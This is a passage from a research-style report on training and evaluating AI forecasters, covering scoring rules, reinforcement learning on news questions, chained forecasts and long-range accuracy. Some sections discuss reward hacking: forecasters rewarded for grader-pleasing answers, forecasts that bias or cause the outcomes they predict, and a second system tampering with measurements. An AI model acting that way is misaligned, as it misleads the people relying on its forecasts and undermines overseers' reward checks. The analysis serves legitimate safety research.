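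The main difference is what settles the bets. Logical induction uses a program that produces proofs from a chosen set of axioms. Pallavi Sudhir and Tran-Thanh use play and observation, so their bets can include claims about the physical world, and the price of a "for every year" claim depends directly on bets about particular years.

Neither method can score a belief about how many Americans had caught the coronavirus by March 2021, because that claim doesn't break down into future observations that would each settle part of it. Pallavi Sudhir and Tran-Thanh discuss a similar claim, "Bob committed the crime". No later observation will directly reveal whether he did, but his guilt would make some observations more likely, such as missing office supplies if someone hires him. They leave betting on such claims as an open problem. A full solution would have to decide which hidden facts are worth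 naming and how to settle bets on them, and they think it would do essentially the same job as an intelligent agent.

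## Training an AI forecaster when outcomes come late or never

Developers can train a language model to make higher-scoring forecasts by using the score as a reward. This works well for questions that resolve within weeks. For a question about 2060, developers have to reward something else in the meantime, and the model may learn to earn that substitute reward without getting better at forecasting.

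### Learning from events that have resolved

A developer can train a forecaster on past events instead of waiting for new ones, as long as the model is given only news from before a chosen date. In *Future-as-Label*, Turtel, Wilczewski and colleagues (2026) trained the open model Qwen3-32B this way on 5,120 yes-or-no questions built from news articles. A second model, Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash, used later news to record what happened, without access to the forecasts.

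The training method was *reinforcement learning*, which makes a model more likely to produce the kinds of answers that earn higher rewards. For each question, Qwen3-32B reasoned to a probability four separate times. Each answer's reward was the logarithm of the probability it gave to the actual outcome, which is log loss with the sign reversed. The training program subtracted the average of the four rewards from each one, then adjusted the model to make the reasoning behind above-average answers more likely and the reasoning behind below-average answers less likely.

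Suppose the four answers are 0.5, 0.6, 0.7 and 0.8, and the evidence supports 0.7. The table shows each answer's reward relative to the group's average.

| Answer | If the event happens | If it doesn't | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | −0.247 | +0.413 | −0.049 |
| 0.6 | −0.065 | +0.189 | +0.011 |
| 0.7 | +0.089 | −0.098 | +0.033 |
| 0.8 | +0.223 | −0.504 | +0.005 |

If the model's honest forecast is 0.7, that answer never gets the highest reward on a single question. Training pushes the model toward 0.8 if the event happens and toward 0.5 if it doesn't. The 0.7 forecast earns the highest average reward only over many similar questions, so this kind of training needs many resolved events.

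Turtel and colleagues tested the trained model on 500 more news questions and on 293 questions that people had written for Metaculus, all with forecast dates after the training period. The table gives Brier scores.

| Model | Metaculus questions | News questions |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B before training | 0.247 | 0.243 |
| The same, median of seven answers | 0.239 | 0.248 |
| Qwen3-32B after training | 0.179 | 0.198 |
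| Qwen3-235B, untrained | 0.211 | 0.226 |

Before training, the model did barely better than someone who always answers 50%. Afterwards it beat a model seven times its size. Its calibration error, the average gap between its probabilities and how often the events happened, fell from 0.218 to 0.104 on the Metaculus questions and from 0.173 to 0.060 on the others.

Some of the answers may have been in Qwen3's original training data. Turtel and colleagues say that every training event came after the model's knowledge cutoff, but Chandak and colleagues note that Qwen3 has no official cutoff date and that its weights came out in April 2025, after some of these events. Qwen3's poor scores before forecasting training suggest that it had memorized few of the answers. For this report, a more important limit is that the questions resolved within days or weeks.

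Chandak and colleagues built their own system, OpenForecaster, by training the smaller Qwen3-8B on about 52,000 questions that a language model wrote from news articles. The questions were open-ended, such as who would become Ukraine's prime minister, so the model had to give both an answer and a probability that the answer was right. A model that reasons badly can still be rewarded on a yes-or-no question half the time, but it will rarely guess the right name by luck.

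When the researchers trained the model on open-ended questions using only a version of the Brier score as the reward, it answered "Unknown", with a probability near zero, about 40% of the time. A guess with a 10% chance of being right scores an average of 0.01 under that rule, and "Unknown" scores zero, so guessing raised the reward very little. Adding one point for a correct answer raised the average for the same guess to 0.11, and "Unknown" fell to about 4% of answers. The extra point doesn't depend on the stated probability, so the model still got the highest average score by stating its probability honestly.

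On 302 test questions from May to August 2025, OpenForecaster had a better Brier score than GPT-OSS-120B, a much larger model. The method may not transfer to every setting. *AlphaBet* (Ye, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) applied it to GLM-4.5-Air, which searches for its own evidence. The Brier score improved from 0.612 to 0.583 on one benchmark but worsened from 0.731 to 0.765 on another. These scores are the sum of the errors on every possible answer, so they can be as high as 2. After training, the model also searched and read less.

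Training on past events has a further weakness because the answer to one question can reveal the answer to another. Paleka and colleagues give the example of a model that trains on "Who will win the election?" and then on "Who will win the primaries?" Putting the questions in date order removes that leak, but the model then always practises on events that come soon after the ones it has already learned about, which prepares it poorly for forecasting years ahead.

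### Which reward to use

Under both log loss and the Brier score, a model does best on average by reporting the probability it believes, but the two scores differ in how strongly they separate answers at different points on the probability scale. Suppose a model samples the answers 2% and 10%, and the event then happens. The log rewards for the two answers differ by 1.61 and the Brier rewards by 0.15. For answers of 40% and 60%, the gaps would be 0.41 and 0.20. A model trained on log rewards therefore learns mostly from surprising outcomes to questions where its forecasts were near 0% or 100%.

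In *How Proper Scoring Rules Shape LLM Forecasting* (2026), Turtel, Wilczewski and colleagues measured how much the choice of proper scoring rule matters. They trained GPT-OSS-120B on 7,076 questions with horizons of 7 to 90 days, using five different proper rules and keeping everything else the same, then tested each version on 965 held-out questions. All five versions beat the untrained model, whose Brier score was 0.186. In the main comparison, each model did better on the rule it was trained with. The Brier-trained model had a Brier score of 0.1648, compared with 0.1653 for the log-trained model, which had the better log score.

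That result didn't hold when the researchers trained each version three times with different random seeds. On average, the log-trained models did slightly better even on Brier score, at 0.1651 versus 0.1662. That gap is smaller than the spread between runs of the same version, so I'd treat the two rewards as producing equally accurate models here.

The two rewards led to different kinds of error, and this difference was consistent across the seeds. The Brier-trained models' forecasts carried more information about which events would happen. The log-trained models were less biased toward high or low probabilities, and their answers varied less at random. A developer who can average many answers to each question might therefore prefer the Brier reward, since averaging reduces random variation, while one who will act on a single answer might prefer the log reward. The study covers only one model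 and one set of news questions, so its results are a reason to test both rewards.

How the training program scales rewards can matter more than the choice of scoring rule. The four-answer method is a version of *group relative policy optimization* (GRPO), and standard GRPO also divides each relative reward by the standard deviation of the group's rewards. In the earlier example, that standard deviation is 0.18 if the event happens and 0.34 if it doesn't. Dividing by it makes the relative rewards nearly six times larger if the event happens but only about three times larger if it doesn't. The answer 0.8 then has an average relative reward of 0.45, compared with 0.27 for the honest answer of 0.7, so the model learns to exaggerate.

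Ye and colleagues show that this step in effect changes the probability the model is trained toward. With large groups, the new target is each outcome's probability divided by the standard deviation of the rewards under that outcome, then rescaled. In the example, the target moves from 70% to about 82%. When they trained GLM-4.5-Air with and without the step, the probabilities from the version with it got steadily worse during training, under both Brier and log rewards. That version picked the right answer about as often, so a developer who tracked only accuracy would have missed the decline. Turtel and colleagues leave the step out in both of their papers, as do Chandak and colleagues.

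### Getting more from each outcome

Because outcomes are slow to arrive, one training environment, *FutureWorld* (2026), stores a model's forecasts on live questions and fills in the rewards once the events resolve. Ye and colleagues instead use each final outcome to score several forecasts. Their system, AlphaBet, forecasts the same event on several dates, using only the news available on each date. This turned 1,028 events into 3,965 training tasks.

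Training on multiple dates per event instead of one improved the Brier score from 0.668 to 0.626. The gain was 0.017 for forecasts made within three days of the end and 0.072 for those made more than 14 days ahead. This is encouraging for longer horizons, but these horizons are still only weeks, and all the forecasts about one event are scored against the same outcome, so chance affects them together.

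A forecaster can also be trained on market prices instead of outcomes. Levy (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning for LLM-based Event Forecasting*, trained small Qwen models to match current prices on 512 Polymarket questions, most of which had not yet resolved. Training cut the smallest model's average cross-entropy against the prices from 1.66 to 0.42. That model has 1.5 billion parameters, and the much larger Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 0.62. The small model learned to imitate the market, which may or may not make it better at predicting events.

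Levy chose to train on prices because models had learned so little from single outcomes. Models trained on resolved questions drifted to answering 50% every time. Levy adds in an October 2026 note that these runs used the standard-deviation step, which weakens the evidence against training on outcomes. The success of *Future-as-Label* with outcomes also suggests that the failure isn't general.

*Advancing Event Forecasting through Massive Training of Large Language Models* (Lee, Yang and colleagues, 2025) argues that whether outcomes or market prices make better training labels depends on how many similar events there are. Suppose an event has a 50% chance. Its outcome, coded as 0 or 1, is always 0.5 away from the correct probability, whereas a market price might be only 0.1 away, which makes its squared error 25 times smaller. But the luck in outcomes averages out, so with more than 25 similar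 events the average outcome is the better guide if the prices all err in the same direction. A survey, *LLM-based Agents for Forecasting and Prediction* (Xu, Tang and colleagues, 2026), describes the choice as trading variance for bias.

### Rewarding forecasts that look good

Most questions about the distant future have neither an outcome nor a well-informed market. A developer could instead have another model grade the answers immediately. *Recursive forecasting*, an April 2026 post by Arun from the AI safety organization Redwood Research, describes how this might go wrong. In the post's scenario, an AI system makes excellent forecasts up to a month ahead, because its developer could check those during training. For anything later, the developer rewarded whatever a grader liked at the time. Asked in August about a November election, the system gives an answer that is more polished than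 its short-range forecasts but much less accurate. The system could have made a better forecast, but its training had not rewarded it for trying to do so.

The story is invented, and the best evidence on quick grading is more favourable. In *Belief-State Management Meets Rubric Rewards for Agentic Forecasting*, Chai, Liao and colleagues (2026) trained a 35-billion-parameter model without giving the training program any outcomes. A judge model, GLM-5.2, graded the forecaster's searches, use of evidence, reasoning, probabilities and notes at each stage. Serious errors, such as inventing a fact, lost the forecaster a full point.

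The forecasts still became more accurate. On 229 ForecastBench questions, the Brier score improved from 0.192 to 0.151 with one training algorithm and to 0.176 with another. On 126 Polymarket questions, it improved from 0.162 to 0.147 with the first algorithm and to 0.160 with the second, but both scores were worse than the market's 0.134. A judge seems able to recognize good forecasting habits well enough to reward them.

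There are reasons to be cautious about this result. In a simpler setup, where the judge gave one mark for the whole attempt, the first algorithm worsened the Polymarket score by 0.017. The researchers also checked 150 forecasting attempts by existing systems and found that those with clear mistakes in the reasoning picked the right outcome about as often as those without, so it isn't clear that the judge's marks track what makes a forecast accurate. The researchers could see that the training had helped because all the test questions resolved within weeks, but nobody could run that check on forecasts for 2060.

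### Training each forecast toward the next one

Arun proposes breaking a distant forecast into short steps. In August, the developer asks the system what it will say in September. In September, the developer asks what it will say in October, and in October, who will win in November. Each answer is rewarded for being close to the next one, and the October answer for being close to the result. Every reward arrives within a month, so even a system that values only near-term rewards has an incentive to answer the August question well. A comment on the forum post *higher order forecasts* suggests the same kind of chain for a question about 2050, with a link for each year.

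An honest forecast is best at every step, provided the later forecasts are honest too. In October the system should report its real probability. In September it should report the probability it expects, on average, to give in October, which by the martingale property equals its real probability in September. The same reasoning applies to August.

This closely resembles *temporal difference learning*, an established method for training systems whose rewards come late. Its update rule is

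*V*(*s*) ← *V*(*s*) + *α*[*r* + *γV*(*s*′) − *V*(*s*)]

Here *V*(*s*) is the estimate in the current situation and *V*(*s*′) is the estimate in the next one. The learning rate *α* sets how far each update goes, *r* is any reward received between the two situations, and *γ* is a discount for delay. The election forecasts have no intermediate rewards and no discount, so *r* is 0 and *γ* is 1. The rule then moves each forecast a fraction *α* of the way toward the next one, and the last forecast the same fraction of the way toward the outcome.

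Suppose the system gives a candidate 50% in August, 60% in September and 70% in October, and the candidate wins. With a learning rate of 0.1, the forecasts change like this:

| Month | Forecast | Target | Updated forecast | Updated forecast if the outcome were the target |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| August | 0.50 | 0.60 | 0.51 | 0.55 |
| September | 0.60 | 0.70 | 0.61 | 0.64 |
| October | 0.70 | 1 | 0.73 | 0.73 |

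The updated forecast is the one the system would give the next time it faced a similar situation. So far, the win has affected only the October forecast. After another similar election, the September forecast would move toward 0.73 instead of 0.70, and the win would affect the August forecast one election after that.

The advantage of accepting that delay is that the targets are much less noisy. If a 50% forecast typically moves five points in a month, next month's forecast has a variance of 0.0025 around it, compared with 0.25 for the outcome. The two targets have the same average if the later forecasts are right, but any errors in the later forecasts carry over to the earlier ones. Developers can also choose a target in between, for example by training August's forecast toward October's. *Non-Asymptotic Convergence of Stochastic Iterative Algorithms* (2026) describes the whole range, from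 using only the next estimate to waiting for the full result.

The method has worked on related problems. *Demonstration-Free Success-Probability Reward Learning for Generalist Robot Policies* (2026) compares ways of training robots to estimate, while they work, how likely they are to complete a task. Estimates trained toward the next estimate followed the robot's progress more consistently than estimates trained directly on success or failure. But a robot's attempt ends quickly, and its result is always available. Arun reports no experiment with election-style chains, and AlphaBet passes no credit between its forecast dates.

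Arun's aim also differs from that of ordinary temporal difference learning. The proposal assumes that the system can already forecast well and needs a reason to do so, so explaining the rewards might be enough, even before any training. This works only if the system believes that the developer will come back each month and give the promised rewards.

### How a small bias grows

A chain of forecasts can magnify a bias that would hardly matter in a single forecast. Suppose a system is slightly biased toward optimistic answers, as if it received a bonus of 0.04 times its report on top of a Brier reward. If its honest forecast is *m* and it reports *p*, it gains 0.04*p* from the bonus and loses (*p* − *m*)² in expected score. Its expected total is highest where the slopes of the gain and the loss are equal, 2(*p* − *m*) = 0.04, so its report is 0.02 too high.

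Suppose the honest probability is 60% throughout, and the reward leads the system to report two points more than it expects. In October it reports 62% for the election. In September it predicts its October report, so it expects 62% and reports 64%. In August it predicts its September report and gives 66%. The bias has grown from two points to six over three forecasts. If the system had been asked in August about the election itself, with the same reward, it would have reported 62%.

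Arun notes that the bias grows linearly under the Brier reward and exponentially under the log reward. The log reward is still much safer for rare events because, with the same bonus, its bias starts much smaller. For an event with an honest probability of 1%, three steps raise the report to 7% under the Brier reward and to 1.13% under the log reward. After 50 steps, the report reaches 100% under the Brier reward and about 7% under the log reward.

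Not every error builds up like this. If the system lacks the knowledge to forecast elections, that weakness enters once, at the last step, and the earlier answers pass it along unchanged. Arun also expects training to correct a bias that repeats, because each report misses its target in the same direction. The correction will be quick in the middle of the chain and slow at the end. When forecasts typically move five points a month, it takes about six elections to estimate the average miss with a standard error of two points. For the October forecast, which is scored against a yes-or-no outcome, the same precision takes about 600.

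### When no outcome ever comes

Without an outcome, nothing ties the chain of forecasts to the world. A system that repeats the same forecast every month passes the martingale tests, and it also matches its next forecast perfectly. In the update rule, *V*(*s*′) − *V*(*s*) is then zero, so the system learns nothing. Arun calls a final reward based on the truth "essential" for this reason.

Training a model to agree with itself has the same limit. *From Drift to Coherence* (2026) proposes a training loss that makes a language model's successive beliefs behave like a martingale, on the theory that the model has a stable belief but doesn't reach it immediately. This training may well make the model's answers steadier, but not necessarily correct.

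Later forecasts can still be useful training targets if they contain new information. Lee and colleagues suggest training a model on its own later forecasts for questions too vague to resolve, such as whether ChatGPT has been good for English teaching. A forecast made after five more years of classroom studies could teach the earlier model which way the evidence tends to go. But this training only passes information from later forecasts to earlier ones, so something else has to make the later forecasts accurate.

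A developer can train a forecaster on observations even if nobody will ever learn the true number of infections. Using sequential log loss, the developer could ask the system to forecast the result of each new antibody survey and, after each survey, reward it with the logarithm of the probability it gave to the actual result.

Adding surveys to the chain isn't enough, because a system could learn to forecast them well without changing its stated belief about infections. As in scoring, the developer can use one fixed model to turn that belief into a survey forecast. The system then loses reward if its belief doesn't fit the surveys.

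The funding example shows how weak the resulting signal can be. Suppose the system samples four beliefs that the research method works, 0.2, 0.4, 0.6 and 0.8, and the method does work. If the agency announced this, the 0.8 answer would score 0.59 above the group's average. If only a project's result is available, the four beliefs become forecasts of 0.44, 0.48, 0.52 and 0.56 that the project will succeed. The 0.8 answer then scores 0.117 above average after a success and 0.124 below after a failure. Since a working method succeeds 60% of the time, its average advantage is 0.021 per project, about 28 times smaller than with an announcement.

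No published experiment seems to have trained a language model this way on a hidden quantity. The formula is thoroughly tested, since language models learn to write by minimising the log loss on each next piece of text. The closest forecasting work in the survey by Xu and colleagues rewards models at every step of a numerical series, and some of those models improved. But those models were predicting the series itself, so the results don't show whether better forecasts of observations would lead to better beliefs about a hidden quantity behind them.

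### Forecasts that change the outcome

All these methods assume that the forecast doesn't affect what happens. Suppose a health ministry publishes an AI system's forecast of a medicine shortage, and people stockpile when they read it. The chance of a shortage is 10% if the forecast is zero and rises steadily to 90% if the forecast is 100%. Only a forecast of 50% would match the chance of a shortage once published.

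| Published forecast | Actual chance of a shortage | Expected Brier score |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 10% | 0.10 |
| 50% | 50% | 0.25 |
| 100% | 90% | 0.10 |

The accurate forecast gets the worst score. A system trained on these rewards could learn to say that a shortage is certain and so help to cause one, because extreme forecasts make the outcome easier to predict. It could also learn to say that there will certainly be no shortage, which would be better for patients but no more honest.

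Live training creates this incentive to influence outcomes, and so does a chain of forecasts that runs for years while people act on them. Training on past events doesn't, because a forecast made today can't change last year's outcome. Arun imagines several AI companies asking a forecasting system whether their competitors will stay cautious. The system predicts that they won't, so each company speeds up to avoid falling behind, which makes the forecast come true.

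The simplest protection is to keep training forecasts from anyone who could act on them until the question resolves. That works for a test but defeats the purpose of a public forecast. Arun mentions asking what would happen if nobody saw the forecast. This removes the incentive in principle, but the answer can't be scored against the real outcome. Xu and colleagues list this feedback among the field's open problems.

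The final measurement can also be wrong, or someone can tamper with it. As with wrong labels, the last forecaster in the chain then does best by predicting the official record, including its errors. Every earlier forecaster predicts that forecast, so the forecasts can all agree with each other and match the record while misstating the chance that the claim is true.

A measurement can mislead even if no one tampers with it. Arun gives the example of forecasting which method will best detect hidden faults in AI systems, when researchers measure success on faulty systems they built themselves. The forecaster is rewarded for naming the method that will do well on those systems, even if it would miss faults that arise naturally.

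The risk grows if developers train a second system to obtain favourable forecasts from the first, because the second system may find ways to influence the measurement. Arun therefore recommends using chains only for forecasting, and only for events that resolve well before anyone is likely to gain control of the rewards. Ending the chain just before that point isn't enough, because the last forecaster may already be giving the answers that whoever takes over would reward. It is safer to end the chain at an earlier warning sign that people can still measure reliably.

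## Whether short-range accuracy carries over to the long range

Almost every score and reward described so far is based on events within days, months or a few years of the forecast. Anyone who uses those scores to choose a forecaster for 2060 assumes that forecasters who are accurate on short-range questions will also be accurate on long-range ones. Few records can test this assumption. Open Philanthropy's *How accurate do long-range (≥10yr) forecasts tend to be*, a review by a grant-making foundation, found the historical record hard to learn from, partly because many old forecasts were too vague to grade.

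### Political forecasts 25 years on

The best evidence about human forecasters comes from *Long-Range Subjective-Probability Forecasts of Slow-Motion Variables in World Politics* (Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues, 2023). In 1988, 13 people estimated the probability that each of 21 candidates, nearly all of them countries, would declare itself a nuclear power within 5, 10 and 25 years. Another 34 people did the same in 1997 and also forecast border changes and secessions in 40 cases. The researchers chose these topics because they change slowly, which gives long-range forecasters a fair chance of being accurate. The last 25-year forecasts came due in 2022. The table gives Brier scores.

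| Forecaster | 5 years | 10 years | 25 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear status: specialists | 0.02 | 0.03 | 0.05 |
| Nuclear status: others | 0.03 | 0.06 | 0.08 |
| Nuclear status: base rate | 0.02 | 0.09 | 0.10 |
| Borders: specialists | 0.06 | 0.07 | 0.15 |
| Borders: others | 0.06 | 0.07 | 0.15 |
| Borders: base rate | 0.09 | 0.11 | 0.17 |

The base-rate rows show the score for giving every case the frequency with which the events actually happened, which nobody could have known in advance. At 10 and 25 years, the nuclear specialists beat both that benchmark and the other forecasters. Over 25 years, they gave an average probability of 72% to the events that happened and 9% to those that didn't, compared with 52% and 13% for the others. On questions about borders, specialists had no advantage.

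The nuclear result depends less on the distant future than it seems to, because a 25-year forecast also covers the first ten years. India and Pakistan held their tests in 1998 and North Korea in 2006. Across the two rounds, there were five cases of a country going nuclear within 25 years, four of them within ten. The fifth was North Korea's test for the 1988 group, which had only four specialists. Four of the nine border changes came after the tenth year, and the forecasters' lead over the base rate on borders fell from 0.04 at 10 years to 0.02 at 25.

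Adding up risk over time is one skill that could plausibly transfer. If an event has a 10% chance in each five-year period, its chance over 25 years is 1 − 0.9⁵, or 41%. Most people who started at 10% or more raised their later forecasts by too little, and the nuclear specialists came closest to the correct figures. An evaluator can check today whether a forecaster adds up risk correctly on a question about 2060, although the formula assumes constant risk.

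The 1997 group also estimated the chance of nuclear war. Specialists put it at 5% within 10 years and 11% within 25, while the others said 13% and 18%. No nuclear war occurred, so the specialists scored better. But the two groups gave nearly the same answers for 50 years (29% and 30%) and 100 years (40% and 42%), so the early scores don't help in choosing between their long-range forecasts. Tetlock and colleagues also calculate that a nuclear war before 2007 would have reversed the early result, giving the specialists an average log loss of 3.21, worse than the others' 2.63.

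### Early accuracy and views on long-run risk

In the 2022 tournament on existential risk, specialists were more pessimistic than superforecasters, especially about AI. Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) report in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* that four months of discussion moved neither side much. Early scores might have helped to settle the disagreement.

The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* compares participants' views on long-run risks with their accuracy on the 38 of 172 questions that had resolved. The correlations were all close to zero, and none was statistically significant. The most accurate forecasters so far were not consistently more or less worried than the rest.

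This doesn't show that forecasting skill declines over longer horizons, because nobody yet knows which long-run views are right. The test could also have missed a modest relationship. Even if all 169 participants had answered every question, a correlation would have needed to reach about 0.15 to be significant. If half the variation in early scores was luck, a true correlation of 0.2 would have shown up as 0.14, below that threshold.

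The early questions may also have tested the wrong skill. Individual forecasters failed to beat two simple algorithms, one that predicted no change and one that extended the current trend. The institute attributes this to the many questions about rare events that didn't happen or trends that continued. A good score on such questions is weak evidence that someone can anticipate a break in a trend, and these breaks may matter most over several decades.

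Scoring better on AI progress alone doesn't necessarily make a group's views on AI risk more accurate. Specialists gave an average probability of 24.6% to what AI systems actually achieved on four tests, compared with 9.7% for superforecasters. But specialists did worse on climate technology. Their median forecast for the 2024 price of hydrogen made with renewable electricity was $3.50 per kilogram, while the superforecasters' was $4.50 and the actual price was $7.50. A general tendency to expect fast technological change would produce both results, though the specialists in the two fields were different people.

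### AI systems at different horizons

ForecastBench is well designed for studying how accuracy changes with the *horizon*, the time between a forecast and the observation used to score it, because it includes each dataset question at eight horizons, from 7 days to 10 years (Karger and colleagues). Most of the answers aren't in yet, and Good Judgment pointed out in April 2026 that the resolved questions were mainly those with the shortest horizons. The superforecasters answered in July 2024, so their three-year forecasts come due in July 2027 and their ten-year forecasts in 2034. The near-parity between AI systems and superforecasters is therefore a short-range result.

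Even over short periods, which forecaster is more accurate can depend on how far ahead they are predicting. *LLM-as-a-Prophet* (2025) grouped forecasts on prediction-market questions by how long remained before the answer was known. Some language models beat the market when more time remained, but the market overtook them near the end because its prices reflected breaking news faster. Someone who tested only the final hours would have concluded that the market was better throughout.

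*LEAF* (2026), a newer benchmark, scores each event forecast at six points, from 100% of the time remaining down to 10%. This puts short and long questions on one scale, but it mixes forecast horizons, because the 10% point falls one day before a ten-day question ends and more than a month before a one-year question ends.

Comparing short questions with different, longer ones can be misleading. niplav, a blogger who analysed data from the forecasting sites Metaculus and PredictionBook, found that forecasts made further ahead were generally less accurate. Yet forecasts on questions that stayed open longer were no worse overall, and if anything slightly better. One possible reason is that people write long-range questions about unlikely events, which are easy to score well on. A forecaster who knows the exact probability expects a Brier score (lower is better) of 0.05 for events with a 5% chance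 and 0.24 for events with a 40% chance. A benchmark with rare events at long range and events with near-even odds at short range would therefore make accuracy appear to improve with distance.

The forum post *Data on forecasting accuracy across different time horizons* plots the Metaculus community's actual Brier scores beside the scores its forecasts would get if they were perfectly calibrated. If both scores get worse at longer time horizons, the forecasters are less certain and their forecasts reflect it, but if only the actual score gets worse, they are becoming overconfident.

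### Unfamiliar kinds of question

Questions can differ from those on a benchmark in ways other than how far ahead they look. In an agenda published in November 2026, Alexander asks how AI forecasters' success declines as questions become less familiar, and singles out conditional questions, causal questions and questions about AI itself.

Only the first has a reported result, the Forecasting Research Institute's finding that AI systems did worse on conditional questions in late 2025. The institute expects a better measurement within months. For causal questions, Alexander describes a method that would be too laborious for people. An AI system could forecast the outcome under all 1,024 combinations of ten yes-or-no background conditions, such as whether the economy was already weak, and then compare cases that differ only in who won the election. At least one company is trying something similar,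 but nobody has published a study of how well it works. The institute's experiments with the game *Freeciv* could test the method if causal questions are harder than ordinary ones by about the same amount in the game as in the real world.

Alexander argues that the best forecasters, human and machine, have underestimated AI progress every year. In summer 2026 they gave a 5% chance that AI would solve one of the Millennium Prize problems in mathematics that year. AI solved one in September. An event with a 5% chance happens one time in 20, so a single miss means little, but repeated misses in the same direction are evidence of bias.

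The forecasts don't all err in the same direction, however. The AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026) cites a survey whose respondents expected AI to score 88% on SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing software faults, by the end of 2025, but the best score was 81%. The same respondents underestimated the leading AI companies' combined revenue by about half. Some of the experts Alexander mentions doubt that AI progress is a special problem for forecasters.

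### Grading a scenario partway through

Forecasts about AI's long-term effects are hard to check early. Experts surveyed for *Forecasting AI Progress* (Gruetzemacher, Dorner and colleagues, 2020) ranked validating partly unresolved forecasts among the field's top priorities. *AI 2027*, a scenario published by the AI Futures Project in April 2025, is a prominent attempt to forecast AI's long-term effects. In it, AI takes over coding around the start of 2027 and becomes superintelligent, far beyond human ability, during that year.

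The group grades its scenario by giving each measurable prediction a speed multiplier, where 1 means events are on schedule and 0.5 means they are moving half as fast. For example, the scenario predicted that the best SWE-bench Verified score would rise from 72% to 85% by mid-2025, but the actual best was 74.5%. That is a gain of 2.5 points out of the predicted 13, or a multiplier of 0.19 if progress is treated as linear. OpenAI's revenue, however, was slightly ahead of schedule. The group averaged the multipliers within categories, combined the categories, and concluded in February 2026 that progress was running at about 65% of the scenario's speed.

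The group then stretched the rest of the timetable. In the scenario, coding is automated about 21 months after publication. At 65% of that speed, it would take 32 months, which moves the date to late 2027. The group expected growth in computing power and staff to slow, so it moved the date again, to mid-2028.

The grade depends heavily on what is counted. Seven of the 15 predictions concerned computing power, so that topic gets nearly half the weight in an equal average, which is 75%. The median of all 15 is 84%. One prediction, about the length of coding tasks that AI can complete, scored 1.04 against the group's original model but 0.66 against a graph the group had drawn incorrectly from that model.

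Revised estimates of the past cause another problem. Suppose the scenario expected AI to raise the speed of research from 1.2 to 1.5 times normal, and later evidence suggests that it rose from 1.1 to 1.3. The rise was two-thirds of the predicted one, but measured from the scenario's starting point of 1.2, it looks like only one-third. The AI Futures Project's *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) reports that a downward revision of this kind explains part of its low grade for research speed.

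That August update put the overall speed at 70% to 90%. The group had dropped some older predictions, including the mid-2025 benchmark scores, so the higher grade doesn't by itself show that progress had accelerated. At 75% speed, the scenario's date for automated coding becomes mid-2027.

A speed grade can show that a scenario is badly off course, and it gives a rough correction if the scenario has the order of events right. It can't test whether automated coding will lead quickly to superintelligence, because a scenario with the same predictions for 2025 and 2026 but a long plateau afterwards would get the same grade. *AI 2027* also gives a single path without probabilities, so the grade isn't a proper score and doesn't penalise overconfidence.

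A single number also hides predictions that can't be measured as a speed. For example, the group judged that by August 2026 China had not centralised its AI projects as the scenario described. An independent project, *AI 2027 Tracker*, instead gives each prediction one of six statuses, including "Ahead", "Behind" and "Not Yet Testable". The last status at least shows which predictions remain untested.

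### Why skill might last or fade

Tetlock and colleagues describe two camps. "Moderate Meliorists" expect some topics to remain predictable for decades, because stable causes govern them and good forecasters know what those causes are. "Radical Skeptics" expect small disturbances to grow until nobody can forecast better than chance, and they attribute long-range successes to luck or easy questions.

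Short-range accuracy may carry over to the long range for some kinds of knowledge and not for others. Suppose a country is either in dispute with its neighbour or at peace, and has a 5% chance of switching each year. A forecaster who knows today's situation can give a 95% chance that it will be the same next year. That figure falls to 80% after five years and 54% after 25, which is close to even. By then, knowing today's situation is almost no help, but knowing how often such disputes start and end is still useful. An AI system that forecasts well because it reads the news quickly mostly knows about the current situation, while one that forecasts well because it chooses sensible base rates knows more about how often situations change.

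Base rates are useful only while the world keeps working the same way. Tetlock and colleagues suggest that the best forecasters might suffer most when it changes, because their forecasts stay closest to the assumption of constant risk. Long-range forecasts also provide little feedback. A system can learn from thousands of one-month forecasts, but it would have to wait until 2051 to see how its first 25-year forecasts turned out.

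### What results would decide it

The most direct test would follow the same forecasters on the same questions and check whether their early scores predict their later ones. The later score should count only what happens after the early period, or the two scores will share outcomes, as they did in the nuclear study. For example, if a forecaster gives an event a 30% chance of happening within 10 years and a 50% chance within 25, and it hasn't happened after 10, the forecast for the next 15 years becomes 0.20/0.70, or 29%.

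There would be strong evidence that short-range accuracy carries over if the forecasters who scored best in the early period also scored best in the later one, across several topics, and beat simple trend extrapolation. If the later period had plenty of events and the two rankings were unrelated, the sceptics would have the better case. If the later period had few events, the question would stay open, because almost everyone would score well by predicting no change.

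Tetlock and colleagues propose that the two camps bet on such studies in advance. They measure the advantage of expertise as an *effect size*, the average gap in scores divided by how much that gap varies between questions. As an illustration, sceptics might expect an effect of zero beyond five years, with a standard deviation of 0.1, and Meliorists might expect 0.20, with a standard deviation of 0.15. If both bets follow normal curves, they imply these odds:

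| Effect found | Which side the result favours |
|---|---|
| 0 | Sceptics, by 3.6 to 1 |
| 0.1 | Neither, at about 1.1 to 1 |
| 0.2 | Meliorists, by 4.9 to 1 |
| 0.4 | Meliorists, by about 800 to 1 |

In the old forecasts, specialists did better than the other forecasters on nuclear status, with an effect of 0.40, but slightly worse on borders, with an effect of 0.08 that could be chance. Those results can't settle the bet, because the researchers already knew them when they suggested the terms and had deliberately chosen slow-moving topics. Sampling error in a small study would also bring all of these odds closer to even.

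The next large set of tournament questions resolves in 2030. The Forecasting Research Institute can then check whether the people who were accurate on questions that resolved by 2025 are still accurate on forecasts five to eight years ahead, and whether those who do well on these longer forecasts hold different views about the risks of the next century.

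## Designing and running a long-horizon evaluation

The 2030 results will come from questions written in 2022. An evaluator who starts a study today can arrange to get useful evidence every quarter, but has to make most of the decisions before any of it arrives. "Has AI progress sped up?" is a good practice question because it will never formally resolve, but a relevant public index changes every few weeks.

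### Say what the question means

Nobody can observe AI progress directly, and saying it has "sped up" means nothing without a period to compare with. The *Epoch Capabilities Index* (ECI) makes the question of whether it has sped up more precise. It combines results from many benchmarks into one score for each AI model, and the highest score so far is called the frontier. In data from 1 September 2026, Epoch AI found that the frontier had risen by 14 points a year since September 2024, when the first reasoning models (which work through a problem step by step before answering) came out. The frontier for non-reasoning models had risen by 6 points a year.

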